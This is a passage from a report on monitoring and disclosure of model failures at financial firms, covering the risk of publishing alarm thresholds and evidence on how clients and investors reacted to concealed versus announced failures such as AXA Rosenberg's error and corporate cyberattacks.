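The cumulative-sum rule from earlier in this report shows how much attackers could gain from knowing a threshold. Suppose a bank uses the rule to monitor daily fraud reports, with the same figures as in the customer-call example and an alarm threshold of 40. A gang that adds ten frauds a day triggers an alarm after about eight days on average, by which time it has committed about 84. If the gang knows the settings, it can work out that adding only two a day delays the alarm to about 100 days. It can then commit about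 200 frauds, more than twice as many, although it has to wait much longer for the money.

Secrecy gives only partial protection, since fraudsters can test a bank's limits with small payments, and malware authors can run their files through a copy of the detector. But secrecy makes their work slower and more expensive, which is a good reason to keep exact settings private. The rules a firm uses to choose which cases to label are also worth keeping private, because an attacker who knows them can avoid the sample.

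The best reply to the objection is that clients don't need to know the thresholds, only how often the system fails, how long the firm takes to notice and what it does for the people affected. A bank could publish a yearly statement such as this invented one: "Our monitors raised 20 alarms, of which four were genuine. We found two further failures without an alarm. The median time from the start of a failure to its discovery was 12 days, and the longest was 70. We told all affected customers within 30 days." A fraudster could not learn from this statement how large a payment could be without attracting attention.

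The FCA's experiment supports this division, since borrowers who saw the exact rule became worse at recognising wrong decisions. The result concerns thresholds in credit decisions rather than in monitors, but it weakens the assumption that clients benefit from every detail. Supervisors do need the monitor's thresholds, which the firm can give them in confidence.

Even published outcomes and response times can help fraudsters. If a bank reports that it typically takes 12 days to notice a new method, a fraudster knows roughly how long to use one before changing it. The bank can limit this by combining figures for different kinds of failure, publishing them only once a year, and leaving out any weakness it has not yet fixed. It should still tell affected customers about a failure without waiting for the yearly statement, since they may need to correct a credit record or replace a card.

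Publishing these figures could also tempt a bank to raise its thresholds so it has fewer alarms to report. This is another reason to include failures found without an alarm, as the invented statement does.

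## What clients and investors did after real failures

Most experiments on trust involve small bonuses or imaginary savings. After a real failure, pension funds move hundreds of millions of dollars and shareholders sell at a loss. But real failures have no control group, and clients often learn of the failure, their losses and the firm's conduct at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these made them leave.

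### AXA Rosenberg's clients

In April 2010, AXA Rosenberg's clients learned of the coding error in its risk model, and soon afterwards that senior staff had concealed it. The firm managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009 and $29 billion in June 2011, according to Insurance Journal. AXA Rosenberg's own figure for December 2010 was just over $30 billion, so nearly all of the fall came in 2010. Most stock markets rose that year, so unless the firm's portfolios did much worse than the market, clients must have withdrawn about $40 billion, more than half of what it managed.

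The starting point is uncertain because Next Finance gives the same $70 billion figure but dates it to 2007. If that date is right, part of the fall came from the 2008 crash and from clients who left before they knew of the error.

Some large clients left AXA Rosenberg within weeks of the disclosure. *AXA Rosenberg Case Rattles Investors*, from the law firm Berman Tabacco, names four public pension funds, in Los Angeles, Ohio, Florida and Fresno. The firm represents investors, so it had an interest in the story, but a Florida official also confirmed to Professional Pensions that the state's fund had ended a $400 million mandate.

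Poor returns could explain some of the withdrawals. Clients had complained about performance before the disclosure, and many quantitative funds had struggled since the market turmoil of August 2007. If clients would have withdrawn a fifth of their money in 2010 anyway, that would account for $14 billion, or about a third of the outflow. For poor returns to explain all of it, clients would have had to withdraw more than half of the firm's assets for that reason alone in the same year that the error became public, which seems unlikely. The two explanations also overlap, since the error caused some of the poor returns.

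The effects of the error and the concealment are harder to separate. Investor Daily reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's put two of the firm's funds on hold in April, when it first heard of the error. The agency downgraded them after an outside review confirmed the concealment. This suggests that the concealment did further harm, but Rosenberg and other senior people were also leaving their posts, which could have justified a downgrade by itself.

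The best comparison would be a similar manager that found a similar error, told its clients within days and published its client flows, but no such case appears to be on the public record. Firms that report a small error and repay clients promptly attract little attention, so it may leave out the cases in which candour worked.

The withdrawals may have cost AXA Rosenberg more than the legal case. Assuming an annual fee of 0.4%, losing $40 billion in assets would cost the firm $160 million a year. Two years of lost fees would exceed the roughly $310 million that the case cost the firm and its founder.

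### Share prices after breaches and AI failures

An event study measures how a company's share price moves around an announcement, usually after subtracting the movement expected from the wider market. Most of the relevant studies concern cyberattacks rather than model failures. Cyberattacks are an imperfect substitute, but like model failures, they can stay hidden for months, and the company often decides when to disclose them.

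Three recent studies take their cyber incidents from different sources. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) uses news headlines. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) uses a commercial database of news reports. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) uses the reports that US-listed companies have had to file since 2023 on incidents important to investors.

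| Source of incidents | Number | Trading days covered | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 2012–2022 | 167 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.7% to −0.9% |
| Database of news reports, 2012–2022 | 776 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.3% |
| Mandatory filings, up to November 2025 | 54 | 1 before to 5 after | −3.1% |

The first two effects are small and uncertain. Celeny and colleagues could no longer distinguish their effect from zero once they accounted for the fact that similar companies' shares tend to move together and that prices swing more around news of an attack. In the larger study, the effect was also indistinguishable from zero over 11 days.

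Block's larger figure comes entirely from companies worth less than $2 billion, which lost an average of 7.5%. Larger companies gained 0.4%. Block also did not subtract market movements, so some of the change may be unrelated to the attacks.

Investors' expectations also seem to affect losses. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies lost 0.8% after a first attack but only 0.1% after a repeated one. Companies with above-average privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others, perhaps because investors had trusted them more.

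There is less evidence on AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Accuracy failures reduced it more than safety, privacy or fairness failures did. Silent failures are often accuracy failures, but investors can react to them only once they are public. The harm may also reach a vendor's clients. *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that ethical failures in AI hurt the companies that buy from the firm responsible.

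*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21% after AI incidents. The study covers only five US firms, so a single collapse could produce most of that average. For example, four losses of 2% and one of 97% would average 21%. This makes the figure unreliable for estimating what an AI failure would cost a bank's shareholders.

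### Announced by the company or exposed by others

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) is the most useful study for judging companies' candour. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, and groups them by how investors found out. It counts an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without announcing it and an outsider then discovered it.

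| How investors found out | Attacks | Share price after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announced the attack | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| An outsider exposed an attack the company had withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider reported an attack the company considered immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the losses after exposure were statistically significant. They were larger, at 4.8% over 30 trading days, when the company had stayed silent for at least two weeks.

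Companies tended to withhold the worse attacks, so these figures do not show that the same attack would have cost a company a fifth as much if it had disclosed it. Among the few companies that published a damage estimate, the damage averaged 1.8% of the company's value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for announced ones. That 1.2-point difference could account for over a third of the 2.8-point gap in share-price losses. Companies that withheld attacks were also smaller on average and had weaker financial controls, so investors may have had other reasons to sell.

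After controlling for the damage an attack caused, Amir and colleagues found an additional loss of about 2.3% when a company had withheld news of the attack. This is the most direct evidence that investors punish silence itself, but it rests on only 38 damage estimates, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

A company can also announce an attack without being very open about it. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) examined whether US companies timed their announcements for days when the business press was busy with other stories. INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022) reports that they did, and that the timing reduced the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million. Some of the mild reactions to voluntary announcements may therefore have occurred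 only because few investors noticed.

Amir and colleagues suggested that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of their study. The filings Block studied come from such a rule, which requires companies to report serious attacks even if they would rather hide them. The average fall of 3.1% after these filings is much closer to the figure for exposed attacks than to the one for voluntary announcements. We would expect this if voluntary announcements are followed by smaller falls partly because companies choose to announce mild attacks. The comparison is rough, though, because small companies made up nearly half of Block's sample.

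As a rough estimate from the share prices, if announcing an attack costs a company 0.72% of its value and exposure after hiding one costs 3.56%, silence is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 20%. But a company with a bad attack to hide would probably lose more than 0.72% by announcing it. Adding the 1.2 points of extra damage raises the cost of announcing to about 1.9%, which makes silence cheaper on average up to a 54% chance of exposure.

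Nobody knows how likely an attack is to be exposed, because attacks that stay hidden never enter the data. Using a model of managers' decisions, Amir and colleagues estimate that companies announced attacks only when investors already saw at least a 40% chance that one had occurred. That figure depends on an assumption about how damage varies between attacks. Without the assumption, the minimum is 20%.

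### What customers did

A company's share price reflects expected fines and lawsuits as well as lost business, and it can recover while customers are still leaving. Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that investors reacted only briefly to a company's first breach, but that the breach affected company policies for up to five years.

The best evidence on bank customers is a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which Celeny and colleagues cite. It found that deposits fell significantly at banks that had suffered a data breach, and that sales fell at other breached companies. Moving a deposit takes some effort, so falling deposits are a better sign of lost trust than survey answers. However, a breach exposes customers' own data, while a failing credit model may harm only a small share of a bank's customers, most of whom never find out.

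Surveys probably exaggerate how many customers leave after a cyber incident. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite research by the security company Vercara in which 75% of US consumers said they would stop buying from a brand that had suffered one. If they did, a typical attack would ruin a retailer, and its share price would fall by far more than 1%.

There is little good public data on account closures and complaints after silent failures. Complaint counts would also leave out cardholders who switch to another bank's card without complaining after a wrongly declined payment.

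### Whether candour keeps clients or drives them away

Little evidence supports the claim that candour mainly drives clients away. Companies that themselves announced they had been attacked lost less than 1% of their value on average, and the true effect could be zero. AXA Rosenberg's clients did leave after an error was disclosed, but the firm had concealed it for months, so their departure is better evidence of how clients react to late disclosure than of how they react to candour.

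The claim that candour preserves trust has somewhat better support. Losses were larger when firms withheld news of attacks, which agrees with the University of Arizona experiments, where exposure by others reduced trust more than disclosure did. But neither result shows that a candid firm keeps all the trust it had before the failure.

Trust seems harder to repair in practice than in the laboratory. In Han and Ko's experiment, a brief explanation restored most of the trust people had lost after one error. But 14 months after AXA Rosenberg's disclosure, its assets were still less than half their earlier level. Its clients had lost real money, and the explanation came late. A pension fund that has already hired a new manager also has little reason to pay to switch back, even if it trusts the old one again.

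Share prices fell more after costlier attacks and barely moved after minor ones. In some earlier experiments, by contrast, people lost trust in an algorithm after an error, however serious it was. A monitor that stops a failure early could therefore protect a firm's share price even if it does little to preserve individual customers' trust.

Advertising the monitor is riskier. In the German experiment on automated advisers, certificates and proofs had no clear effect on how much people invested. The companies with strong privacy policies lost more value after an attack. If clients treat monitors the same way, a firm that promotes its monitor may gain little trust beforehand and lose more when the monitor misses a failure. This is only a plausible guess, because privacy policies are not monitors.

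A better test would record when each firm learned of a failure, when it told clients and how many clients left over the following year. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) offers a starting point, since it matches 1,901 AI incidents with the disclosures of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. Bank supervisors could add the dates and account closures, because they can ask firms for unpublished records. They could then compare failures of similar size that firms disclosed within days with those disclosed only months later.
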